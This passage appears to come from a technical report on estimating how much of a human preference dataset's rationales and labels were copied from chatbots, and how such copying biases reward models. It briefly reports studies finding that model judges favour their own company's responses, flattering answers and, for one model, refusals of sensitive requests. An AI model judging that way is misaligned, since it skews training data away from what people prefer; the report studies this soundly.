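A placebo test runs the estimator on data from before chatbots, where α should be close to zero. Any result clearly above zero shows an error in the human reference or in the method. In a control year before ChatGPT, Lee found that some expressions appeared to be 30 times as common as expected, because the mix of journals and the use of headings in abstracts had changed. A new rating form could easily have a similar effect on rationales.

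The placebo test should span the same number of years as the real comparison. If the human text dates from 2022 and the raters worked in 2026, a test that predicts only one year ahead will understate the possible drift. Lee ran tests from one to four years ahead. When the true value was zero, the single-word bound was 0.1 to 2.2 points, and the bound from a set of words was at most 2.9. Results for 2026 well above those levels are hard to attribute to ordinary changes in language. However, placebo tests can't detect changes that began with chatbots, including people's adoption of chatbot words.

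Placebo tests are also a weak check on the model reference. If no model text is present and the human reference is right, then f = p, and the one-word formula gives zero whatever value of q the auditor uses. With many words, the choice of model corpus matters somewhat, as it did when Liang and colleagues switched to a Claude corpus. But an auditor could still get a low placebo result with a model corpus that misses most of the model text raters paste.

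Seeded mixtures cover this gap if the auditor makes them difficult enough. If the same chatbot and prompt produce both the model corpus and the seeded text, the test mainly checks whether the statistics work. A better test leaves one chatbot out of the corpus and uses it only for the seeded text, then repeats this for each chatbot. Some seeded text should also come from prompts that ask for a plain or casual style. The resulting errors indicate how wrong the estimate could be if raters use a chatbot or prompt the auditor didn't anticipate.

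The auditor should also have the model write all of a simulated cheating rater's rationales. Real model use tends to be concentrated among particular raters, so scattering model-written sentences at random through the dataset makes the test easier than the real task.

### Comparing several vocabularies

Topics, fashions and models affect different kinds of words differently, so comparing estimates from separate vocabularies provides another check. Before comparing them, an auditor should correct each estimate using its own seeded mixtures. The table applies this correction to ICLR 2024, using Liang and colleagues' published tests on ICLR 2023 reviews. The last column gives the uncorrected estimates for NeurIPS reviews from before ChatGPT. All figures are percentages.

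| Vocabulary | ICLR 2024, as published | ICLR 2024, corrected | NeurIPS, 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 10.6 | 10.1 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Adverbs | 9.1 | 10.9 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Verbs | 13.5 | 12.3 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Nouns | 12.5 | 14.1 | 2.1 to 3.8 |

The correction narrows the range of the adjective, adverb and verb estimates from 4.4 points to 2.2, but it moves the noun estimate further from them. In the NeurIPS reviews, the noun estimate also rose more than the others over a period before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that changing research topics had already made it unreliable. An auditor with these results would have good reason to set the noun estimate aside and report roughly 10% to 12%.

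Sentence structure could provide a check that doesn't depend on particular words. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that research abstracts written after 2022 vary less in how deeply their clauses are nested. Many rationales are too short for this check, though. Comparing estimates from different features also can't rule out an error that affects all of them. For instance, if raters ask for a casual style, every vocabulary may give too low an estimate.

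### New human text, written under supervision

Newer human text would correct for drift, but people may have used chatbots to write some of it. Suppose an auditor collects a new human reference online and finds the example word in 1.2% of its sentences. Either of two things could produce this rate. People may have started using the word more, in which case the true α is 5.3%. Or people's usage may be unchanged and models wrote 5% of the supposedly human text (0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 5.0 = 1.2), in which case the true α is still 10%.

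In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) studied impure reference samples in particle detection, where even laboratories struggle to obtain pure samples of neutrons or gamma rays. They show that two impure references can still determine the pure distributions if the impurities in the two add up to less than 100% and each pure distribution is irreducible with respect to the other, meaning that neither is a mixture containing the other. The first condition is easy to meet here. The second requires that some sentences are written only by people and others only by models, and an auditor can't test that assumption from the data.

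The auditor needs some text whose origin is certain. One way to get it is to have a random sample of the project's own raters do part of their normal work under supervision, on a computer with no access to a chatbot. This addresses several sources of error together, because these raters have the same first languages, see the same kinds of tasks and have had the same exposure to chatbots as the project's other raters.

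This text doesn't have to replace the old human reference, which would require a large amount of it. The auditor can instead run the existing estimator on it, as a present-day placebo test. If e is the estimate for the dataset and e₀ is the estimate for the supervised text, the corrected value is

α = (e − e₀) / (1 − e₀).

In the drift example, e is 10% and e₀ is 5%, which gives the correct 5.3%. The formula is exact for one word and should be a reasonable approximation for many. About 2,000 supervised sentences would be enough to measure e₀ to within very roughly 1.6 percentage points, if the sentences were independent. This figure is scaled from the interval that Liang and colleagues report for ICLR 2023. It would be better to get the sentences from 100 people writing 20 each than from 20 people writing 100 each.

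Raters who know someone is watching may write more carefully and use more formal words, which would raise e₀ and make the corrected estimate too low. Comparing each rater's supervised text with their own earlier submissions helps because it removes differences between raters. If most raters write much the same way in both settings and a few change completely, extra care under supervision probably doesn't explain those few.

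### Why intervals are often too narrow

Using a chatbot is a habit, so one rater's rationales tend to have the same origin. If an auditor draws 200 raters at random from a large project and takes 100 rationales from each, the hundredth rationale from a rater adds much less information than the first, but the usual formula treats all 20,000 as independent observations. Liang and colleagues' theorem about sample size also assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply here.

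The standard adjustment divides the number of items, n, by a factor that depends on m, the number of items per rater, and ρ, the correlation between items from the same rater:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5 and α at 10%, if one of a rater's rationales came from a model, the chance that another did is 55%. The factor is then 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so 20,000 rationales carry as much information about α as 396 independent ones. The table shows the 95% margin at α = 10% for this and other cases, assuming that the auditor knows who wrote every rationale.

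| Raters | Rationales each | Correlation | Effective sample size | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 20,000 | ±0.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,835 | ±1.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 396 | ±3.0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 398 | ±2.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 1,905 | ±1.3 |

Doubling the number of rationales per rater barely reduces the margin of error, while spreading the same 20,000 rationales over five times as many raters cuts it by more than half. Nobody appears to have published a value of ρ for preference data, so 0.5 is only an illustration. An auditor who knows which rater submitted each rationale can get a rough estimate of ρ by estimating α separately for each rater and checking how much the results vary beyond chance.

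If the 200 raters were the entire project, knowing who wrote each rationale would give its α exactly. But an auditor sees only the words, and word habits also cluster by rater. For example, one person may call every good answer "comprehensive". In the one-word example with 20,000 sentences, 100 from each rater, a within-rater correlation of 0.05 in the use of the word would widen the margin from about ±4 points to about ±10.

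The bootstrap can account for both kinds of clustering if the auditor resamples whole raters. In each round, the auditor draws 200 raters with replacement, keeps all of their rationales and recomputes α. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Lee resampled whole journals instead of individual abstracts and obtained an interval of 30.8% to 35.4% around the 33.0% bound. The human reference also comes from a limited number of writers, so the auditor should resample those writers too.

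Even a correct sampling interval doesn't account for errors in the references. Using adjectives, Liang and colleagues estimated a model-written share of 1.4% ± 0.1 for NeurIPS 2020 and 1.9% ± 0.2 for NeurIPS 2022. Those intervals don't overlap, although both sets of reviews predate ChatGPT. The estimate can therefore change by half a percentage point without any change in model use, which weakens the case that the 0.6-point rise in the Nature journals in 2023 reflected more model use. For EMNLP 2023, the estimates from the four vocabularies differed by up to 14 points, although none had a margin of error above 0.6 points.

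To account for uncertainty in the choice of model corpus and vocabulary, the auditor can repeat the whole calculation with each plausible corpus and each vocabulary that passed its placebo test, then report the range from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit. This interval may be several times as wide as the sampling interval. If it is too wide to be useful, the auditor should find out which choice changes the estimate most and spend the remaining budget on improving that choice. This will often mean collecting more supervised human text rather than more rationales.

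## Estimating model use when the feedback is only a choice

A preference label contains no words, so an auditor can't search it for a model's vocabulary. The auditor can instead have a chatbot judge the same pairs of responses and check how often its choices match the raters'. If some raters copied their choices from a chatbot, the choices will usually match more often than they would if all the raters had used their own judgement.

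### A formula based on agreement

Suppose the auditor has a chatbot judge every pair in the dataset once. Let h be how often people's own choices agree with those judgements, m how often a second run of the same chatbot does, and a how often the labels in the dataset do. (Chatbots generate text partly at random, so m is usually below 100%.) If raters copied a share α of the labels from that chatbot, then

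a = (1 − α)h + αm,

and therefore

α = (a − h) / (m − h).

As an illustration with invented figures, let h be 65%, m 85% and a 67%. Then α = 2 / 20 = 10%.

This is the corrected count again, with "agrees with the chatbot" as the flag. Because people also agree with the chatbot 65% of the time, small errors in h change the estimate a lot. If h is really 66%, the estimate falls to 1/19, or about 5%, and if h is 64%, it rises to 3/21, or about 14%. Errors in m matter much less, since changing m to 80% or 90% gives 13% or 8%.

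Sampling error is also large. With 10,000 independent labels, the uncertainty in a alone gives α a 95% interval of about ±5 points. To keep the error from h within ±2 points, the auditor would need about 44,000 labels known to be human, about a third of the number NVIDIA's raters produced for all of HelpSteer3.

### Where h and m could come from

Published values of h vary too much for an auditor to simply adopt one. *UltraFeedback* (2023) had three students judge each of 400 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time when ties counted as a third option. It agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time, so an auditor who used a majority figure for single labels could be off by about nine points. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which asked which of two arguments was more persuasive, a model agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time. In *Can the Environment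 Speak for Itself?* (2026), the figure was 81.3% on 400 comparisons of dialogue for dementia caregivers, and agreement was much higher when one response was clearly better than when the two were close.

The choice of raters matters as well as the choice of pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. These raters chose the same response as the original label 56.1% of the time, while the dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. Both figures measure agreement between people, but a seven-point gap in h would ruin the estimate.

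The auditor therefore has to measure h on this project's pairs with this project's raters, for instance in the supervised sessions described earlier. It helps if the supervised raters judge pairs already in the dataset, because differences in difficulty then don't affect the comparison.

Choosing the pairs carefully helps even more. Suppose the auditor uses the supervised labels to find pairs on which people agree with the chatbot only 30% of the time, while the chatbot repeats its own choice 85% of the time. If α is 10%, the dataset's labels will agree with the chatbot on 35.5% of these pairs. Overestimating h by one point now lowers the estimate from 10% to about 8%, rather than to 5% as it does on ordinary pairs, and each label carries about seven times as much information. The auditor should choose the pairs with one set of supervised labels and measure h with another. Otherwise some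 pairs will be included only because a few people happened to disagree with the chatbot, and the estimate of h will be too low.

The auditor can estimate m by running the chatbot again. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), individual runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the model's own majority verdict 98–99% of the time on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for comparing chatbots. Two runs should therefore agree about 96–98% of the time. Agreement is lower in other papers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that repeated verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time on 28% of the questions. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases, so two runs agreed at most 74% of the time.

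The order of the responses can also change a model's verdict. *Reliability without Validity* swapped the two responses in pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38.0% of the pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.0%. A rater may paste the responses in either order and will phrase the question differently from the auditor, so the second run should vary both the order and the wording.

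A bigger problem is that raters may use a different chatbot from the auditor's. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that different models agreed on 78% of preferences on average. In *MindTailor* (2026), three models agreed with each other on 82–91% of comparisons of emotional-support replies when neither called a tie, and on 66–76% with ties included. Suppose the raters in the illustration used another chatbot, so the true m is 78%. If they copied 10% of the labels, a is 66.3%, and an auditor who assumes m is 85% will estimate that they copied 6.5%.

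Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the error smaller than it would be if they agreed only when they were right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this especially among models from the same provider or family. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automated judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Pairs on which one chatbot disagrees with human opinion should therefore help identify some raters who used a different chatbot.

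The formula also assumes that each label comes from either a person or a chatbot. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers saw a model's suggested labels before giving their own, and their labels shifted strongly towards the model's. Suppose that raters look at a chatbot's opinion for a fifth of the labels and then agree with it 75% of the time. The dataset's agreement rate is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 75% = 67%, the same as if they had copied a tenth of the labels. For this kind of use, the 10% is best read as the equivalent share of copied labels.

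### Scoring raters on what the chatbot doesn't explain

When several people judge each pair, an auditor can also compare the raters with one another. Agreement is a poor guide to model use, because a rater who copies a good chatbot may agree with the others very well. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and measured how the group's agreement changed. For film ratings, the change was small enough that the model passed a statistical test of whether it was interchangeable with a person. For judgements of political statements, the model didn't pass, but that doesn't show that it could be told apart from the human annotators.

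*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper on "LLM-corrupted" data cited earlier, offers a better method. It builds on peer prediction, a family of techniques that score a person's answers by how well they predict other people's answers, so no answer key is needed. The paper adds a discount for any agreement that a chatbot's labels could explain.

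1. The auditor has a language model label the pairs and groups them by its answer, for example all the pairs where it preferred response A.
2. Within each group, the auditor works out which answers go together. Two answers count as agreeing if raters give them to the same pair more often than chance would produce. If the only options are A and B, this normally means giving the same answer.
3. For each pair that a rater judged, the auditor picks another person who judged it. The rater gains a point if the two agree. The rater loses a point if their answer also agrees with that person's answer to a different pair in the same group.
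4. The rater's score is the average of these results, weighted by the size of each group.

The penalty in the third step distinguishes raters who copy the model from honest raters. Suppose the model always preferred A in a group of pairs. On half of the pairs, A is clearly better and people choose it 90% of the time. On the other half, people are evenly split. Two honest raters agree on the same pair 66% of the time and on two different pairs 58% of the time, because both choose A often. An honest rater's average score is the difference, 0.08. A rater who copies the model always answers A and agrees with an honest rater on the same pair 70% of the time, more than another honest rater would. But the copier's answer also agrees with the honest rater's answers to different pairs 70% of the time, so the copier scores zero. A rater who guesses at random also scores zero.

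### Which conditions failed

The example assumes the copier's chatbot gives the same answers as the auditor's. In reality the two will differ on some pairs, probably those where the choice is close, and people will differ on them too. The copier's choices then share some information with other raters' choices that the auditor's labels don't explain.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their score works against every kind of cheating if two conditions hold. Once the auditor knows the model's labels, a copier's labels must add almost no information about the right answers or about other copiers' labels. To test these conditions, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi each label several datasets three times. Both conditions failed. Even when the same model produced all the labels, two of its runs were still statistically dependent after accounting for the third.

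A weaker requirement is enough if raters cheat only in simple ways, copying or guessing on some pairs and answering honestly on the rest. After allowing for the auditor's labels, the labels of two people must share more information than those of a person and a model, and more than those of two copiers. When the auditor used the same model as the copiers, the first condition always held, and the second failed only for preference labels with GPT-4. In that case, two GPT-4 runs scored 0.256 on the paper's measure of shared information, and two people scored 0.225.

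That exception matters because GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models and the data was the kind used to train reward models. It does little harm while copiers are rare, because raters are then usually compared with honest raters, who have more in common with each other than with copiers. But if half of the raters copied from GPT-4, the copiers would, by these figures, outscore the honest raters on average.

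Zhang and colleagues regard more complex cheating as unrealistic, such as a rater working out an answer and then combining it with the chatbot's by a fixed rule. But a milder version seems natural, in which a rater forms an opinion, checks it against a chatbot and defers to the chatbot when unsure. The weaker guarantee doesn't cover this rater, and it isn't obvious that an auditor should count them as a cheater.

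### How well it found simulated cheaters

The preference experiment used 10,461 comparisons from a dataset published in 2024. Two ordinary raters and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, had rated each comparison on a five-step scale with a tie in the middle. Each person had rated about 180 comparisons on average. Zhang and colleagues treated all these people as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% became model users, who always gave a model's label. Up to another 20% guessed at random, and up to another 20% gave the dataset's most common label on 90% of the questions and guessed on the rest.

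The measure of success was AUC (the AUROC from earlier), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. With GPT-4 as the cheaters' model, the new method averaged 0.85, while the two best of the four older methods averaged 0.70. The new method was also much more consistent across trials. Its AUC was 0.77 or less in the worst tenth of trials, compared with 0.45 or less for the best of the others. An AUC below 0.5 means that a method tends to rank cheaters above original raters.

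The advantage disappeared when the cheaters used a weaker model. The table compares the new method with plain agreement and expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method that alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating how reliable each rater is.

| Cheaters' model | Plain agreement | EM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
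| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

EM easily identifies raters who copy a weak model as unreliable because they disagree with everyone else, but raters who copy GPT-4 look reliable. The new method is therefore most useful when the chatbot's judgement is close to people's, which is also the more likely case now.

Zhang and colleagues found that when 15% of raters copied from a model, an auditor who labelled only half of the questions could still beat ordinary peer prediction in all but one of their settings. An auditor who doesn't know which model the raters used can compute each rater's score against several models and keep the lowest score. This also worked well in a test where the cheaters chose between two models and the auditor had labels from both.

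### From a ranking to a fraction

The method ranks raters but doesn't estimate α. To estimate it, the auditor could flag everyone below some score and correct the count for misclassification. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 allows a threshold that flags about 77% of cheaters and 23% of honest raters. With roughly 230 raters, as in the preference dataset, and a true fraction of 10%, the corrected estimate would have an interval of about ±11 percentage points, even if the auditor knew both error rates exactly.

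Those rates would be hard to learn, because nobody knows which of the real raters cheated. Zhang and colleagues note that some of the people they treated as honest scored below the average cheater, and that some of them may have been cheating. Others may have received unusually difficult questions. The corrected count would also include people who guessed. Their labels are worthless, but they don't belong in α because no model made them. A rater with uncommon but sincere preferences could also get a low score, which is a problem if the buyer wants a range of opinions.

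No published test appears to have used newer models or raters known to have cheated. Research on crowd work still concentrates on text, including *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers about free-text answers. Newer models could help or hurt the method, depending on which model the auditor uses. If the auditor and copiers use the same model and it nearly always repeats its own verdicts, the auditor's labels explain nearly everything two copiers have in common. If the auditor uses a different model, the shared errors that Hossain and colleagues found among strong models could make copiers look like honest people who happen to agree. An auditor rarely knows which chatbot raters prefer.

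Peer prediction also needs at least two raters for each pair. A project that collects only one label per pair can still use the agreement formula.

### Can the reasons stand in for the choices?

Choices are very hard to audit, but estimating α from the rationales instead can give a badly wrong figure for the labels. The table shows this with two invented datasets. In both, people made the choice and wrote the reason themselves for 80% of the items.

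| Choice and reason | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Person chose, person wrote the reason | 80% | 80% |
| Person chose, model wrote the reason | 15% | 0% |
| Model chose, person typed a reason | 0% | 18% |
| Model chose, model wrote the reason | 5% | 2% |
| **α of the rationales** | **20%** | **2%** |
| **α of the labels** | **5%** | **20%** |

A buyer who looked only at the rationales would reject the dataset with fewer model-made labels and accept the other.

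In dataset A, most of the raters who used a chatbot had already chosen a response and only wanted help with the writing. Readers can't tell this from the chatbot's text, because a chatbot will argue for whichever response the rater names. Wu tested this indirectly by letting a model choose between two responses, then telling it that the other one was much better and asking it to reconsider. Across the thirteen models that received this instruction correctly, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. A fluent model-written case for a response is therefore weak evidence that the model would have chosen that response.

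Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the content of reviews rather than their wording, and tested this on reviews of 500 ICLR 2024 papers. They used GPT-4 to turn each review into 19 scores recording whether it praised, criticised or ignored aspects such as novelty and clarity. They then removed what each review shared with a model's review of the same paper and compared the remainder with other people's reviews. This identified simulated cheaters better than comparing the full scores. They describe the method as a preliminary heuristic, and a one- or two-sentence reason for a choice would leave most of the 19 scores empty.

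Dataset B has the opposite problem, since the raters asked a chatbot which response was better and then typed a reason in their own words. An auditor may not be able to detect this from the reasons, because Wu's experiment on Prolific suggests that people don't struggle to defend a choice they didn't make. Each participant chose between two responses 20 times. After four of those choices, Wu used the next page to show them the response they had rejected, tell them they had chosen it and ask them to explain why. Wu had disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to type their reasons. They failed to object in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four swaps. One participant, who had chosen an answer that correctly linked the name "morning star" to Venus, praised the other answer as specific and accurate even though it called Lucifer a planet.

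The reasons people gave after an unnoticed swap were no different in length or timing from their genuine ones, though some described the original choice and others were too vague to match to either response. About 40% of participants also showed some awareness of the swaps, often only in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants who missed a swap believed the choice was their own, unlike a rater who knowingly copies a model's choice. Still, a rater who knows which response to defend, and can see both, should find the task at least as easy. Blocking paste in the rationale box may therefore lead raters who would have pasted a model's rationale to copy only its choice and write the rationale themselves. The estimate of model use in the rationales would then fall, while the labels stayed the same.

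Examining the reasons and the choices together is more informative. The auditor can use the reasons to separate raters who seem to rely on a chatbot for writing from those who don't, and then apply the agreement formula to each group's labels. With h at 65% and m at 85%, the labels with model-written reasons in dataset A would agree with the chatbot 70% of the time, which gives α = 5 / 20 = 25%. In dataset B, the labels with typed reasons would agree 68.7% of the time, which gives an α of about 18%.

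This assumes that h is the same in both groups, which may not be true. If raters who paste their reasons are also more careless with their choices, the choices they make themselves could agree with the chatbot's 60% of the time, and the estimate would rise from 25% to 40%. Supervised labels from both groups would settle the question. With a few hundred labels from each rater, the auditor can also assess raters individually. Over 200 labels, agreement varies by about 3.4 points by chance, so a rater who always copies should stand out at 85%, unless that person's taste is unusually close to the chatbot's. Over the roughly 19 labels that each person contributed to HelpSteer3 on average, agreement varies by 11 points, and many raters who always copy would be impossible to tell from honest ones.

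## How model-made labels change what a reward model learns

The effect of labels copied from a chatbot on a reward model depends on which response the chatbot prefers and how strongly people prefer the other one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this effect for a single pair of responses.

### The effect on one pair

Let h now stand for the probability that a person prefers response A to response B, and m for the probability that the chatbot does. (In the agreement formula, these letters stood for rates of agreement.) If raters copy a share α of the labels on this pair, the share of labels that favour A is

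p = (1 − α)h + αm.

A Bradley–Terry model fits the pair best when its predicted probability, σ(r(A) − r(B)), equals p. The gap between the two scores is then the log-odds of p:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose 55% of people prefer A, the chatbot picks A 95% of the time, and α is 10%. Then p = 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.59, and the score gap rises by 0.16, from 0.20 to 0.36. For small α the rise is about α(m − h) / (h(1 − h)), which also gives 0.16 here. The reward model still ranks A first, but its score gap is 1.8 times what human labels alone would produce.

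The formula doesn't depend on why some labels lean one way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply it to labels from raters under stress. In their illustration, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which produces a score gap of 0.12.

A chatbot's preference for flattery could have the same effect. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to agree excessively with the user. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while three commercial models chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. If h is 50%, m is 80% and α is 10%, p is again 53%.

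### When the preference reverses

If people prefer A and the chatbot prefers B, copying shrinks the gap and eventually changes its sign. That happens when p falls below one half, at

α* = (h − ½) / (h − m).

If the chatbot picks A only 5% of the time, α* is 10% when people favor A 55 to 45, and 40% when they favor A 80 to 20. The table gives α* for other cases.

| People's split between A and B | Chatbot picks A 5% of the time | 20% of the time | 40% of the time |
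|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| 55 to 45 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 65 to 35 | 25% | 33% | 60% |
| 80 to 20 | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| 95 to 5 | 50% | 60% | 82% |

Contested pairs therefore reverse first, although their scores don't necessarily move the most. With m at 5% and α at 10%, the score gap on a 55-to-45 pair falls from 0.20 to zero. The gap on a 90-to-10 pair falls more than three times as far, from 2.20 to 1.48, but A stays well ahead.

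Contested pairs are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a public dataset, and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Over three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, so most weren't simply mistakes.

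A chatbot that gives the same verdict every time has an m near 0 or 1, even on close questions. Adding an option such as "hard to say" can reveal uncertainty that a forced choice between A and B hides. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models had that option when answering questions about court opinions, and they were less certain where people disagreed.

A model's label also depends on how the rater asks for it. *Whose Gold?* (2026) changed only the format a model had to answer in, and the model gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 pairs. Of the verdicts that changed, 146 moved from A to B and only 3 from B to A. So raters who phrase the question differently may copy opposite answers from the same chatbot, which moves m towards the middle and raises α*.

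### Where models and people disagree

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compared three models' preferences with human labels on 27,734 pairs, after removing prompts with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1 matched the human label on 70.0% of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 68.0% and Gemini 3 Flash on 70.5%. On academic and legal advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 matched users' preferences only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Reddit votes may reflect more than the quality of the advice, but a figure that low suggests that the model and the users prefer opposite things.

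On academic questions, GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal answers, while people tended to prefer concise, informal ones. On legal questions, it favoured advice to file a lawsuit or install surveillance equipment less than Reddit users did. In the main dataset, all three models favoured responses that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people slightly disfavoured them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also more likely than people to prefer responses that refused sensitive requests.

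GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Wedgwood and colleagues think that differences over harmful content explain part of this gap, so it may not all be favouritism. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports a broader tendency among language models to choose text written by a language model. People's choices varied with the kind of text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 28% of the time, but its paper abstracts 60% of the time. The models' tendency matters for preference data when a person wrote one of the two responses. If models wrote both, a preference for one company's style could still matter.

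Raters who use different chatbots won't cancel out each other's effects, because different models tend to make the same errors. Wedgwood and colleagues' three models agreed on about 82% of pairs. These figures imply that when one model disagrees with the human label, another also disagrees about 70% of the time. If their disagreements were independent, the rate would be about 30%. Part of the overlap must come from unusual human labels, which any sensible judge would contradict.

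Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, largely rules out that explanation by comparing models' answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine models, from seven families, were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent votes, and about 2.0 on a test of preferences between responses.

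### Why random flips are a poor stand-in

If a chatbot disagrees with raters on 35% of labels, a little more than in Wedgwood and colleagues' main dataset, replacing every rater with the chatbot would change 35% of the labels. A reward model trained on the chatbot's labels would learn something very different from one trained on the raters' labels with 35% flipped at random, even though the same number of labels would have changed.

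If each label flips with probability ε, the share of labels favouring A changes from h to h + ε(1 − 2h). For any ε below one half, this moves the share towards 50% without crossing it. At ε = 35%, an 80-to-20 pair becomes 59 to 41, and a 55-to-45 pair becomes 51.5 to 48.5. The majority preference stays the same in both pairs, but a buyer would need about 11 times as many labels to detect it in the closer pair.

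*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested noise on about this scale. The noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels, following the Bradley–Terry formula, so close pairs flipped more often than clear ones. Performance still improved with more data in nearly the same way as it did without noise. The paper suggests that the noise averages out but that more samples are needed. This kind of noise can't reverse a preference on average, because the better response is always more likely to win a comparison.

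When annotators copy labels from a chatbot, the share of labels favouring A becomes a mixture of h, the share of people who prefer A, and m, the share of chatbot labels that favour A. If h is 55%, m is 5% and the copied fraction α is 20%, only 45% of the labels favour A, even though most people prefer it. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't remove this bias, and it makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

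Quality control can make this worse. If three raters judge each such pair and the buyer keeps only the pairs with unanimous verdicts, B wins 65% of those. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same general point about stressed raters, that checks based on agreement don't remove a bias the raters share.

One consistent bias in models, favoring a response for its position, does act like random noise if the project shuffles the responses. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred whichever response came second 61.2% of the time. A reward model scores each response separately, without the order as input, so it cannot learn a preference from this bias after shuffling.

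People's errors can also be systematic. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So h is what these raters would choose, which may differ from what they would think after careful reflection.

A chatbot may even represent the majority better than one rater does. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a model agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the person it replaced did in 84.1% of comparisons. If a chatbot mostly sides with the majority, copying its answers strengthens a preference that most people already hold. The reward model would then learn a stronger preference than the population holds. This is a smaller problem than learning the opposite preference, but it still matters to a buyer who wants to know how divided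 people are.

### Copied, changed and reversed

Many copied labels match the choice the rater would have made, so the share of labels that change is only α, the share copied, times the rate at which the model and the rater disagree. If 10% of labels are copied and the disagreement rate is 35%, 3.5% of labels change. The share of pairs on which the reward model's learned preference reverses can be larger or smaller than either the share copied or the share changed.

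The table shows this with three invented datasets. In each, the chatbot disagrees with raters on 35% of labels and always labels a given pair the same way. In the third column, raters copy 10% of the labels on every pair from the chatbot. In the last column, they copy every label in one language, which accounts for a tenth of the pairs, and none in the others.

| People and the chatbot | Labels changed | Preferences reversed, copying spread evenly | Preferences reversed, copying in one language |
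|---|---|---|---|
| People split 65 to 35 on every pair, and the chatbot sides with the majority | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| People all agree on every pair, and the chatbot opposes them on 35% of pairs | 3.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| People split 55 to 45 on a fifth of pairs, where the chatbot sides with the minority, and 70 to 30 on the rest, where it sides with the majority | 3.5% | 20% | 2% |

In the third dataset, changing 3.5% of the labels reverses a fifth of the preferences when copying is spread evenly. Counting reversals can exaggerate the damage, because people were nearly indifferent on those pairs and the reward model becomes nearly indifferent too. A's share of the labels on those pairs falls from 55% to 49.5%, and the score gap goes from 0.20 to −0.02.

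In the first dataset, copying in only one language reverses fewer preferences than evenly spread copying, but the labels on the affected pairs favour B by 100 to 0. The danger is greater in the second dataset. Evenly spread copying there leaves a 90-to-10 majority for the right response on every pair where the chatbot disagrees with people. When the copying is all in one language, the reward model learns the wrong preference on 35% of that language's pairs, including ones on which every person agreed. Its accuracy would fall by only 3.5 points on a test covering all languages, but by 35 points on a test in the affected language.

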